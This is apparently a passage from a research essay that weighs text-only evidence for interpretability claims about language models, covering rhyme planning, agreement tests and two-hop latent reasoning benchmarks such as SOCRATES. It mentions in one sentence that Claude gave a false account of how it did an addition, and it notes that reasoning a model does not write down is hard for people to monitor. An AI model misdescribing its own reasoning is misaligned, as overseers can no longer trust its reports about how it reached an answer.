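Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", preceded by one completed example, and recorded the next word. Of their 458 descriptions, 105 called for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored each article separately. Another 360 sentences tested verb agreement. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is", because one dog remains.

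All the models did well on the common forms, "a" and "are". Their results on the less common forms depended on size:

| Qwen3 model | Wrote "an" where it was right | Wrote "is" where it was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Failed |
| 4B | Sometimes | Just below chance |
| 8B | More often than 4B | Always |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Always |

Hanna and Ameisen tried the same idea in Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the noun. Larger models got "la" right more often, but none exceeded 60%. They suggest that Qwen3 may not be very capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

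The small models failed even though they could do the subtraction. Given either verb, they almost always went on to write the correct number, even when this produced "there are 1 dog". They could find the answer when they had to write it but didn't use it to choose the verb, so the text alone is enough to show that they were improvising.

The successes are harder to interpret. A model might choose "is" by checking whether the two numbers differ by one, without representing the answer "1". Maar and colleagues describe this possibility in a similar test on Gemma 3 27B, which chose the right verb in 97.5% of cases where one item was left and in every case where three were left. A model might also have learned "an accountant" as a single unit, so that it writes "an" as the start of the phrase and not to prepare for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen reply that a model is much less likely to have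 learned "is 1 dog" this way. That is a fair point about verbs, but it doesn't rule out the explanation for articles.

Both papers also forced an incorrect "is" into the text. When Maar and colleagues added it to their prompts, Gemma 3 27B never wrote "1" afterwards. They concluded that the verb alone doesn't cause the number, so when steering changed both words, it had probably changed a representation of the answer. But when Hanna and Ameisen forced "is" in Qwen3 14B and 32B, the models tended to write "1", although the correct number was higher. So in at least some models, a forced word can change the answer it was supposed to depend on. Forced openings in verse could have the same effect, so an ending written after one may reflect the opening more than anything the model had planned.

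After the wrong article, even the best Qwen3 models wrote the expected noun only 30–40% of the time, compared with more than 80% for models above 4B after the right article. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that when a model still writes the noun, its plan may be strong enough to override the grammar. These cases don't seem to be enough to show that, because the description is still in the prompt and makes "accountant" likely at that point whether or not the model had planned the word earlier.

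For the rhyme finding, the main limitation of agreement tests is that the article comes only one word before the noun, while Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote six words of the line before "rabbit". A model could therefore pass every agreement test without having planned the rhyme when it began the line.

### Asking the model for its planned word

An investigator could also pause at the line break and ask the model which word it intends to end on. If the model answers before writing the line, it can aim for the word already in the text. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning, where the plan is part of the output, but we want to know about implicit planning, where it isn't. If the question comes after the line, the model can repeat the last word.

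A better design uses two copies of the conversation up to the line break. In one copy, the investigator asks the model which rhyme word it has planned. In the other, the model writes the line, and the investigator checks whether the line ends with that word.

Some matches will occur even if the model has no access to any plan. If it gives "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4 in each copy, the two will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, because the model is making the same prediction twice. A higher match rate would be only weak evidence of access to a plan, because a model can predict how a line like this usually ends without inspecting its own activations.

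Claude's explanations of its own reasoning are no more reliable, as its false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows. People who write verse often say that they choose the rhyme first and work back from it, and a model trained on their accounts would presumably describe its own writing the same way whether or not the description was true. The description may well be true for rhyme, but we would need other evidence to know that.

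### Why different mechanisms can produce the same text

The limit on all these tests follows from a basic rule of probability. Let r stand for a possible last word of the line. Given the text so far, the probability of any next word is

P(next word) = sum over endings r of P(r) × P(next word | r)

where P(r) is the probability that the line will end in r, and P(next word | r) is the probability of the next word in lines that do end in r. This holds for anything that writes lines, with or without a plan.

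Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the model has written "His hunger", and the line will end in "rabbit" with probability 0.6 or "habit" with probability 0.4. Lines that end in "rabbit" continue with "was like" half the time, and lines that end in "habit" do so 5% of the time. Treating "was like" as one step, we get

P("was like") = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32

Of that 0.32, 0.30 comes from lines that end in "rabbit". So once the model has written "was like", the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.30 / 0.32, or about 0.94. The full table is:

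| | Ends in "rabbit" | Ends in "habit" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continues with "was like" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Continues another way | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

At least three kinds of model could produce this table:

- A storing model works out at the line break that "rabbit" and "habit" are the candidates, keeps that information in its activations there, and consults it at each later word.
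- A recomputing model keeps no candidates. At each word it goes back to "grab it", works out which endings are still possible and how well each one fits, and arrives at the same probabilities.
- An improvising model writes "was like" 32% of the time because it makes sense after "His hunger". When it reaches the end, it picks "rabbit" 94% of the time because that rhyme fits a comparison better.

The third case may be surprising, since the calculation started from the endings. But 0.6 × 0.5 and 0.32 × 0.94 both come to about 0.30, so we can't tell from the table whether the ending shaped the opening or the opening shaped the ending. On a single first line, early stopping could show the probability of "rabbit" rising steadily toward 1 even in a model that never planned.

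We can distinguish the improviser from the other two models by comparing first lines that have nearly the same meaning but different rhymes. Suppose we change "grab it" to "take it", and lines that suit the new rhymes continue with "was like" only 5% of the time. The storing and recomputing models would then write "was like" in 5% of lines, while the improviser would still write it in about 32% because the meaning has hardly changed. With 200 samples per first line, the standard error on the 32% is about 3 percentage points, so the difference would be easy to see and text alone can establish claim (a).

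Behavioral tests can't distinguish a model that stores a planned rhyme from one that recomputes it at each word if both models give every next word the same probability after every possible text. The probability of a line is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the text before it, so the two models also give every line the same probability. Forcing the opening of a line or measuring token probabilities would therefore produce the same results for both.

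Two real models would rarely match this closely. A storing model might cope badly with a forced opening that clashed with its plan, but so might a recomputing model that was poor at weighing the new words against the rhyme. An investigator could interpret the failure only if they already knew something about how the model works. Claims (b) and (c), that the model represents candidate words before the line begins and that this representation drives the line, therefore need evidence from inside the model.

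### Running the tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Maar and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and Hanna and Ameisen tested only Qwen3, so neither paper includes a text-only rhyme test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues based their case for planning on attribution graphs and interventions. Someone may have run a text-only test on Haiku elsewhere, but none of these three papers has results from one to compare with the circuit tracing.

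Such a test would now be difficult to run. On Anthropic's own platforms, requests to the retired model fail, although Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. Google Cloud restricted the model to existing customers and set a shutdown date of July 5, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations (MaaS)* page. The model's status on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, is less clear. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* doesn't list it among the models that have a scheduled end date or those already withdrawn. But a user on AWS's support forum, re:Post, reported that Bedrock had marked it as "Legacy" in one U.S. region. New customers can't use models with that status, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. So a few existing customers may still be able to query the model, but most researchers can't.

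Forced openings very likely worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku while it was available. A developer's post on Qiita, a Japanese programming site, shows one used with the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software maker's release note, states that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support them, so those models are poor substitutes in these tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic recommends as the replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, predates the change, but it may not write verse in the same way as the older model.

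The interface described in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* doesn't return token probabilities, so an investigator would have to estimate them from samples. It already ignored requests for them in September 2025, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was still in service. It also returns only one reply per request, so the investigator would have to send the same prompt many times for each estimate. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, would have to be 1, because lower values make likely words appear more often than they would under the model's own probabilities.

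Anthropic's own staff, or outsiders if the model returns, could run the following test.

1. Write 20 pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, using near-synonyms that don't rhyme with each other, such as "sick" and "ill". Sample 50 second lines for each first line, which gives 2,000 lines.
2. Hide the first line and cut each second line at four points, removing the last one, two, three or four words. Ask the model for a line of verse without mentioning rhyme, supply the shortened line as the opening of its reply, and record the last word it writes.
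3. For each cut, compare how often the openings written for "ill" lead to "-ill" words with how often the openings written for "sick" do. Make the same comparison for "-ick" words, and average over the pairs.
4. Repeat everything with a request for a second line that doesn't rhyme. Any difference that remains comes from small differences in meaning between the synonyms, so subtract it.
5. Put each opening after the other first line in its pair, and count how often the model still finds a rhyme.

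This takes about 22,000 short requests. The 50 lines sampled from the same first line will resemble one another, so the margin of error depends mostly on the number of pairs rather than the number of samples per first line.

If the difference appears only when one or two words are missing, the model prepares its rhymes late, in short phrases. If it remains with four words missing, the model starts preparing much earlier, and claim (a) holds over most of the line. If there is no difference, the model may be improvising, or it may be planning in ways that leave its earlier words unchanged. Finding no difference wouldn't contradict the experiments on the carrot couplet, which showed planning in a single prompt. But we could use the results for individual pairs to estimate roughly how often the model shapes its lines to suit the rhyme, including in poems where the transcoder has no feature for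 the planned word.

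## Two-hop question benchmarks and the problem of shortcuts

Questions like the one about Dallas have right answers, so a computer can mark thousands of them. To test whether a model combines facts, a tester first asks for each fact separately ("Dallas is in the state of" and "The capital of Texas is") to check that the model knows both. The tester then asks the combined question and requires an immediate answer, because a model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" isn't using latent reasoning. A model that knows both facts but gets the combined question wrong has failed to put them together, but one that gets it right may have either combined the facts or used a shortcut.

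Press, Zhang and colleagues started this line of work in 2022 with *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, out of those where it knows both facts.

The gap persists in newer models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks with 100 examples each. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but it didn't improve between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but o4-mini could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered, so its score doesn't measure latent reasoning.

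One of their tasks closely resembles the Dallas question. The model is given the name of a park and has to name the capital of the country it's in. For Mount Rainier National Park, the answer is Washington, D.C. Mount Rainier is in Washington State, so a model that only associates the park with the word "Washington" can produce most of the answer. A benchmark that counts such an answer as combining two facts will overstate how often the model does so.

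### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

In November 2024, Yang and colleagues released SOCRATES, a benchmark designed to exclude such cases. It targets both subject-object shortcuts, which use only the item the question starts from (the head entity), and relation-object shortcuts, which use only the wording of the relation.

The researchers generated about 100,000 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To remove subject-object shortcuts, they discarded every question whose head entity and answer appeared together, under any of their listed names, in any of 4.8 billion documents. About 32,000 questions remained. The final dataset has 7,232, partly because the researchers reduced the size of the largest group.

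Most developers don't publish their training data, so the 4.8 billion documents came from six public collections used to train other models. A head entity and answer that never appear together in these collections might still do so in the private data used to train GPT-4o. As a check, the researchers took the questions whose intermediate entity was a country and also discarded those whose head entity and answer appeared together in Google Search results. Five models still had enough questions left to score, and their scores fell by an average of only about 3% of their original values.

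Counting shared documents doesn't catch every shortcut. The paper's running example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, but she was also born in the United States, so a model could get the right answer from her birthplace without using the year. The researchers excluded questions like this one, where another well-known fact connects the head entity to the answer.

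They also excluded questions where the head entity's name suggests the middle item, as "University of Washington" suggests the United States. For questions involving a university's country or a person's country of birth, they prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either model guessed correctly.

### Latent composability

Relation-object shortcuts depend on the model, so the researchers look for them during scoring. When a model answers a two-hop question correctly, they ask again with the specific information removed. For the Johansson example, one version would ask about "the year the person was born" and another just about "the year". If the model answers either version correctly, they class the question as guessable for that model and exclude it. They also exclude answers in which the model lists several candidates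 or gives the intermediate answer before the final one.

The paper illustrates this with answers from Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In each of these cases, the model knew both single facts:

| The question asks for | Middle item | Qwen 2 72B's answer | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chemistry Nobel winner in Ryan Cayabyab's birth year | 1954 | Linus Pauling | Success |
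| The literature Nobel winner in Nyenrode Business University's founding year | 1946 | Albert Camus (the right answer is Hermann Hesse) | Failure |
| The physics Nobel winner in Turid Balke's birth year | 1921 | Albert Einstein | Guessable: the model also names Einstein when the question gives no year or person |
| The medicine Nobel winner in Lagos State University's founding year | 1983 | "1983: Barbara McClintock" | Unusable: the model wrote the year first |

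The score that results is called latent composability:

latent composability = (questions where the model gets both single facts and the combined question right) / (questions where it gets both single facts right)

Both counts leave out the guessable and unusable questions. Suppose a model knows both facts for 700 questions and answers 250 of the combined questions correctly. Of those 250, 60 are guessable, and for another 40 the model wrote the middle item first. Removing these 100 from both counts leaves 150 correct answers out of 600, a latent composability of 25%. Without the exclusions, the score would be 250 out of 700, or about 36%, equivalent to a compositionality gap of about 64%.

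The rule for guessable questions may sometimes be too strict. Qwen may have worked out that Turid Balke was born in 1921 and recalled that year's laureate, even though it would have named Einstein anyway. The researchers can't tell, so they discard the answer. But a wrong answer to a question about a famous laureate still counts as a failure, so the score could understate what a model can do.

### Countries and years

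Yang and colleagues scored 41 models from nine families. The only Claude model among them was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is larger than Claude 3.5 Haiku but from the same generation. It had the highest latent composability, at 8.4%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-4o.

These low averages hide a large difference between types of question:

| Middle item | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
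| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

More than 96% of the questions have a year as the intermediate answer, so the overall score almost entirely reflects performance on those questions. The researchers acknowledge that the same models would have scored much higher on a dataset made up mostly of country questions.

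The country result is more relevant to the Dallas example, since a U.S. state is closer to a country than to a year. But it rests on only 166 questions, and they cover a narrow range. Of these, 123 ask for a national anthem and 36 for a numeric country code, and none asks for a capital. Even if all 166 counted toward Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, and fewer probably counted because the model has to know both facts. So the result is good evidence that the best models of 2024 could go from a university to its country to that country's anthem without writing the country down, but weaker evidence about places in general.

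Nobody knows why countries are so much easier. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text combines facts about countries more often, so models get more training in using them together. This would be hard to check in a commercial model because, as Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, nobody outside the company can diagnose the cause of such failures without the training data.

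### The gap between latent and written reasoning

The models did far better when they could write out their reasoning. GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and models did about equally well on countries and years. Each model could answer in writing almost every question it could answer latently. So the low latent scores weren't caused by the models failing to understand the questions.

The researchers also told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step, but only internally, and to identify the middle item and use it. It scored 6.1%, no better than before. They suspect that writing out the middle item helps because the model can then read it like any other word in the text. In 96% of the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning and still failed, it had written the wrong middle item.

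Larger models were only slightly better at latent reasoning. On questions where both models in a pair could recall each fact separately, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Size made a much bigger difference when the models wrote out their reasoning.

### How much shortcuts inflate the scores

Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but none of the filters, and graded it without excluding guessable or unusable answers. Models scored about three times as high on it as on the first. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, takes this as evidence that much of the models' apparent reasoning ability is "illusory".

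That conclusion may be too strong. Discarding every question whose head entity and answer share a document also removes many well-known people and places, because famous names appear in more documents and with more other names. Models probably know facts about famous people more reliably, which might make those facts easier to combine even without a shortcut. Part of the drop could therefore occur because the remaining questions involve less familiar facts. Shortcuts could still account for most of it, but the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

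The researchers also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used. They searched Dolma, an open collection of training data, for documents containing both the celebrity and the answer, and found at least one for 85.3% of the 8,693 questions. The share was about 21% for questions asking for a country's name in Urdu and 100% for the 468 questions asking for the capital of a celebrity's country.

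A document that mentions both a celebrity and a capital city makes a shortcut possible, but it isn't evidence that a model used one. The two names might appear together only once, in a list of tour dates, and the model might learn nothing from it. The 85% figure therefore measures the share of questions that are unsuitable for demonstrating latent reasoning, and the models may well have answered some of them by reasoning.

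OLMo 7B allows a more exact test because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published its training data in order, along with 557 snapshots of the model taken during training. Yang and colleagues could confirm that a head entity and answer had never appeared together in any sequence the model saw. They found 110 suitable questions where the model got each single fact right at some point during training. It ever answered the combined question correctly for only 13 of these, but for 12 of the 13 it did so only after learning both single facts. We would expect that order if the model combines the facts, but there is no obvious reason to expect it if the model is guessing. Thirteen successes are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that even a fairly small model can sometimes combine two facts it learned separately.

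Collecting this kind of evidence requires the model's output and a search through its training data, but not access to its activations. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to search public text collections instead.

### Scores for later models

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, published results on a new set of questions with two or more hops. The questions use facts that models know, require an immediate answer, and are meant to be hard to guess. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly.

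The questions differ from those in SOCRATES, so the difference between 8% and 60% doesn't measure progress since 2024. But a model got a third of three-hop questions right without writing down any intermediate steps, which the SOCRATES results gave little reason to expect.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop accuracy in Greenblatt's test rose from 18% to 34% when the prompt included 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on). These tokens contain no information about the answer, but they let the model do more computation without writing down any intermediate step.

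Brauer and colleagues tested the same idea on two-hop questions with the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One question asks for the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. The capital is Chandigarh, so the answer is "h". On 637 such questions, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%.

These questions block the subject-object shortcut differently from SOCRATES. Text about Haryana often mentions Chandigarh, but hardly anyone has a reason to link Haryana with the last letter of "Chandigarh". A tester can therefore use well-known places without searching billions of documents. But there are only 26 possible answers, and a few letters end most place names, so lucky guesses are more likely than with questions about anthems or Nobel laureates.

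If adding filler, such as a row of dots or numbers, can turn wrong answers into right ones, a model that scores low with one form of prompt might do better with another. Its measured score is therefore closer to a lower bound on its latent ability than to a fixed property of the model.

### Why the Dallas prompt would fail the filter

SOCRATES would have excluded the Dallas prompt, because a single document mentioning both Dallas and Austin would have been enough to rule it out. They are two of the largest cities in Texas, so they must appear together in a great many of the 4.8 billion documents, such as weather reports, highway guides and lists of Texas cities. The prompt also has the same problem as the Johansson question, because another well-known fact, that both cities are in Texas, connects the head entity to the answer.

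Some evidence also suggests that shortcuts get stronger the more often two names appear together. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,000 questions with two to four hops. In more than two-thirds of them, the question's starting entity and the answer appeared together in Wikipedia. One example was Fanta and Atlanta, where Fanta's maker, the Coca-Cola Company, has its headquarters. The paper counts 25,834 cases for this pair, which seems high and may include words like "fantasy". In GPT-J, an older open model, questions whose pairs appeared together more often shared fewer important neurons with the single-fact questions. Ju and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger shortcuts, but the differences were small. If their interpretation is right, Dallas and Austin should have a fairly strong direct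 link.

The relation-object shortcut is easier to check. A tester could give Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing the city is" and see whether it still answers "Austin". It probably wouldn't, since it named other state capitals when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited its Dallas features. The memorized link between Dallas and Austin is therefore the main concern.

A tester could try to avoid the problem by replacing Dallas with a small town that never appears in the same document as Austin. Such towns would be hard to find, because almost any list of places in Texas includes the capital. If a town is obscure enough to pass the filter, the model may also not know that it is in Texas. This trade-off probably helps explain why so few country questions remained in SOCRATES.

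Suppose a tester found enough of these towns anyway, and Claude 3.5 Haiku named the right capital for 90% of them. That would be strong evidence that the model can combine a town's state with the state's capital, which is claim (a) for those towns. But it wouldn't show how the model answered the question about Dallas, because a model that can identify Texas as an intermediate step may not need to if it has memorized the answer.

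A very low benchmark score could have cast serious doubt on claim (a) for the Dallas prompt, while a high score could only have made the claim more plausible. If the model had known which state each town was in but almost never named the capital, we would have had good reason to doubt that it combines the facts for Dallas.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that an accuracy score can't show whether a correct answer came from memorized knowledge or from reasoning. Khandelwal and Pavlick support this with evidence from the internals of Llama 3 3B, which gave correct answers both with and without a detectable trace of the middle item. A filter like the one in SOCRATES makes memorization unlikely for the questions that remain, but it doesn't help determine how a model answers the questions it discards.

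This leaves claims (b) and (c) open for the Dallas prompt, since the model gets the same mark for "Austin" whichever route contributed more.

Unlike circuit tracing, benchmarks can measure how often a model succeeds. SOCRATES covers thousands of questions, and anyone can rerun it on a new model. Four months before the Dallas trace, Yang and colleagues already had good evidence from text alone that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could combine facts through an unstated country. After that, it wasn't very surprising that Claude 3.5 Haiku could do the same with a state. The trace added evidence about how the model reached its answer on one prompt.

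### When the general ability is enough

For many purposes, it may not matter which route the model took. Yang and colleagues give safety as one reason to study latent reasoning, because people can't easily monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Someone with that concern wants to know whether a model can reach a conclusion through unstated steps, and through how many. Shortcut-free questions test this more directly than a trace of a single prompt, especially if the model may also have memorized the answer to that prompt. A user who only wants the capital of Texas doesn't need to know the route either. Ju and colleagues accept that shortcuts may do no harm in ordinary question answering, since they lead to the same answer.

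Whether a model uses a shortcut matters when a fact changes. Ju and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to associate the next Olympic Games with Asia. If someone edits the model so that the host country is France instead of Japan, its answer for the continent should change to Europe. A model that uses the shortcut will still answer Asia, because the edit changed only the host country, which the shortcut skips. In tests on GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, Ju and colleagues attributed about 20% of the failures after such edits to shortcuts.

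The same could happen with Dallas. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and Anthropic edited only that fact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The route through Texas would then lead to "Houston", but a memorized link from Dallas would still lead to "Austin". The model's answer would depend on which route was stronger, and we can't determine which is stronger from a benchmark score or the published experiments on the Dallas prompt.

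## Two-hop tests that plant new facts or follow the model's errors

A tester can rule out memorized answers without searching the training data by teaching the model a made-up fact. Suppose someone trains a model on the sentence "Velmora is a town in Ohio" and then asks for the capital of the state containing Velmora. No document links Velmora with Columbus. If the model answers "Columbus" and also names the right capitals for fifty other invented towns in various states, it must be using the new facts.

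The tester can also assign the towns to states at random. If the model's answers follow the assignment, then the assignment caused them, and the model couldn't have guessed them from the towns' names. A benchmark like SOCRATES can't use random assignment, because it is limited to selecting from existing facts.

### Both facts invented

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, made up 693 trios of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born, so Hay is the bridge entity.

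For 450 of the trios, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, with the question answered once directly and once with written reasoning. These examples were meant to teach the model how to combine facts. For the other 243 trios, the data contained only the two single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each item appeared in 30 phrasings, for a total of 68,580 question-answer pairs.

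The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance, and Llama 3 8B got none right.

A score of zero could hide partial success, for instance if the right city was usually the model's second choice. The researchers therefore also measured the loss, which for a one-token answer is

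loss = −log P(correct answer)

A model that gives the right city a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0, and one that gives it 0.4% has a loss of about 5.5. The researchers compared the loss on the true answers with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions. If a model linked Russ to the right city even weakly, its loss would be lower on the true answers than on the shuffled ones. For Llama and Qwen, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training.

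The models might have stored the facts in the wrong order. A model passes through its layers once per token and has to find Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace, so it fails if the marriage is stored in a later layer than the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and the model should get about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also put the facts in the right order by training the marriages into the first 12 or so layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into the next 12. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

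They suggest that the model represents Hay in one form when "Hay" is the answer and in another when a question is about Hay. Training on each fact on its own does not require the two forms to be compatible. Written reasoning avoids this mismatch, since "Hay" then becomes part of the input.

### Facts that appear together

Llama 3 8B did answer some of the test questions correctly when both facts about a trio always appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning because, as the researchers point out, "Russ" then directly predicts "Showing", since the two names occur together. SOCRATES was designed to exclude this kind of shortcut. When the training documents put facts about ten other trios between the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance, although the loss stayed somewhat better than chance.

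The model also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts. The prompt listed the target trio and ten others in random order, so the model had to pick the right city out of eleven. Other models have done poorly on even simpler versions of this task. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. None of the other models reliably beat guessing.

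### One invented fact and one real one

In the first version of their paper, Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine facts without writing out the steps. They suggested that apparent successes with real facts came from memorized answers or from documents that contained both facts.

A later version of the paper, renamed *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, added an experiment that changed the conclusion. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on an invented fact that led to a real bridge entity, as in the Velmora example, where Ohio and its capital are real. The model had to combine the new fact with one it had already learned. Its accuracy averaged about 20% over 17 datasets and varied widely by entity type.

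Since the starting entity was invented, the model couldn't have memorized a link from it to the answer. It might still have guessed common answers, but comparing the loss on true and shuffled answers controls for that, because guessing would lower the loss equally on both. So Llama 3 8B can sometimes combine two facts it learned separately, but it failed about four times out of five. The researchers ran this experiment on only one fairly small model, so we don't know how the ability changes with size.

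The revised paper warns that memorization and shortcuts can make a model look better at latent reasoning than it is, and that artificial experiments can make it look worse. If the authors had run only the experiment with two invented facts, they could have concluded that models can't do latent reasoning at all, and they came close to saying so in the first version.

The revision also increased the number of models tested on real facts from 9 to 19, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of the models scored zero on most types of question when they had to answer immediately. Like Yang and colleagues, the researchers discarded questions whose answers a model could guess from part of the wording.

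### Why real facts may be easier to combine

A model's training data mentions Ohio in a vast number of sentences, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as its subject, but it mentions Hay in only two facts. A model may need training on many facts about an entity before it forms one representation that works in both positions. A tester could check this by training a model on twenty invented facts about each bridge entity, instead of two, and measuring whether two-hop accuracy rises.

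Another possibility is that a model has to learn each fact in the step where it will use it. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), small transformers learned every fact as a single question but couldn't use a fact in a two-hop question unless training had included it in the same step of another two-hop question. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports this restriction only for the second step. "The capital of Ohio is Columbus" has presumably been the second step in plenty of ordinary text, which could explain why Llama 3 8B could use real facts in that step.

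It doesn't explain the results in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024), where Feng, Russell and Steinhardt tested invented facts in both positions. In one dataset, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the researchers asked what language people in his city speak. In the other, it learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, and they asked for the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. The open model OLMo 7B improved on both. However, Feng and colleagues measured the average rank of the right answer among the options, which is easier to improve than accuracy. A model that moves the right answer from 50th to 10th place has learned something but would still answer incorrectly.

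They also found that a model didn't learn to combine new facts when it was trained on all the two-hop statements before the facts behind them. This suggests that models learn the skill during pretraining from examples that build on facts they have already learned.

Other experiments also point to pretraining. Karmim and colleagues found that fine-tuning gave models near-perfect recall of single facts but left two-hop accuracy at chance. Adding two-hop statements to pretraining raised two-hop accuracy to 54% for one group of entities, while a held-out group stayed at 1%. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a standard transformer on a synthetic corpus. It answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity hadn't appeared in a two-hop training example.

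So a model's failure to combine two invented facts is weak evidence about whether it combines facts about Dallas and Texas, which appeared in many contexts in its training data. Success would be much stronger evidence.

### Stating a false fact in the prompt

A tester can also change a fact without training by stating the change in the prompt: "Suppose the capital of Texas is Houston. The capital of the state containing Dallas is". As with the imagined edit to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer "Houston" would suggest that the model went through Texas, while "Austin" would suggest that it used a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

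The model could also answer "Houston" by copying it from the prompt. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) saw small transformers do this in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* They trained the models on an invented set of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions that came with a false premise. The models quickly learned to repeat the item named in the premise, but they never did well on questions where the premise was irrelevant.

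The test therefore needs a question to which the premise doesn't apply. It would also be better to replace Houston with a city that has no particular association with Dallas, such as Duluth, Minnesota. If the prompt says that the capital of Texas is Duluth, the answers would be:

| How the model answers | Capital of the state containing Dallas | Capital of the state containing Oakland |
| --- | --- | --- |
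| Applies the premise to Texas only | Duluth | Sacramento |
| Copies the premise | Duluth | Duluth |
| Ignores the premise | Austin | Sacramento |

If the model answers "Austin" for Dallas, the tester should ask it directly for the capital of Texas under the same premise. If it answers "Austin" again, it has rejected the premise, and the test gives no evidence about its route. If it answers "Duluth", it has accepted the premise, so a memorized link from Dallas may have overridden the route through Texas. This would be some evidence, from text alone, for claim (c), the direct route, but the model might also accept the premise and still be unable to use it in a two-hop question.

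Yamin and colleagues illustrate their paper with a question much like this one, about which country the Eiffel Tower would stand in if Paris were in Italy, but their tests on large models used yes-or-no questions about causes. One prompt gave the premise that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, followed by the question of whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. When the premise contradicted what the models had learned, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, so its failures can't be due to a lack of latent reasoning.

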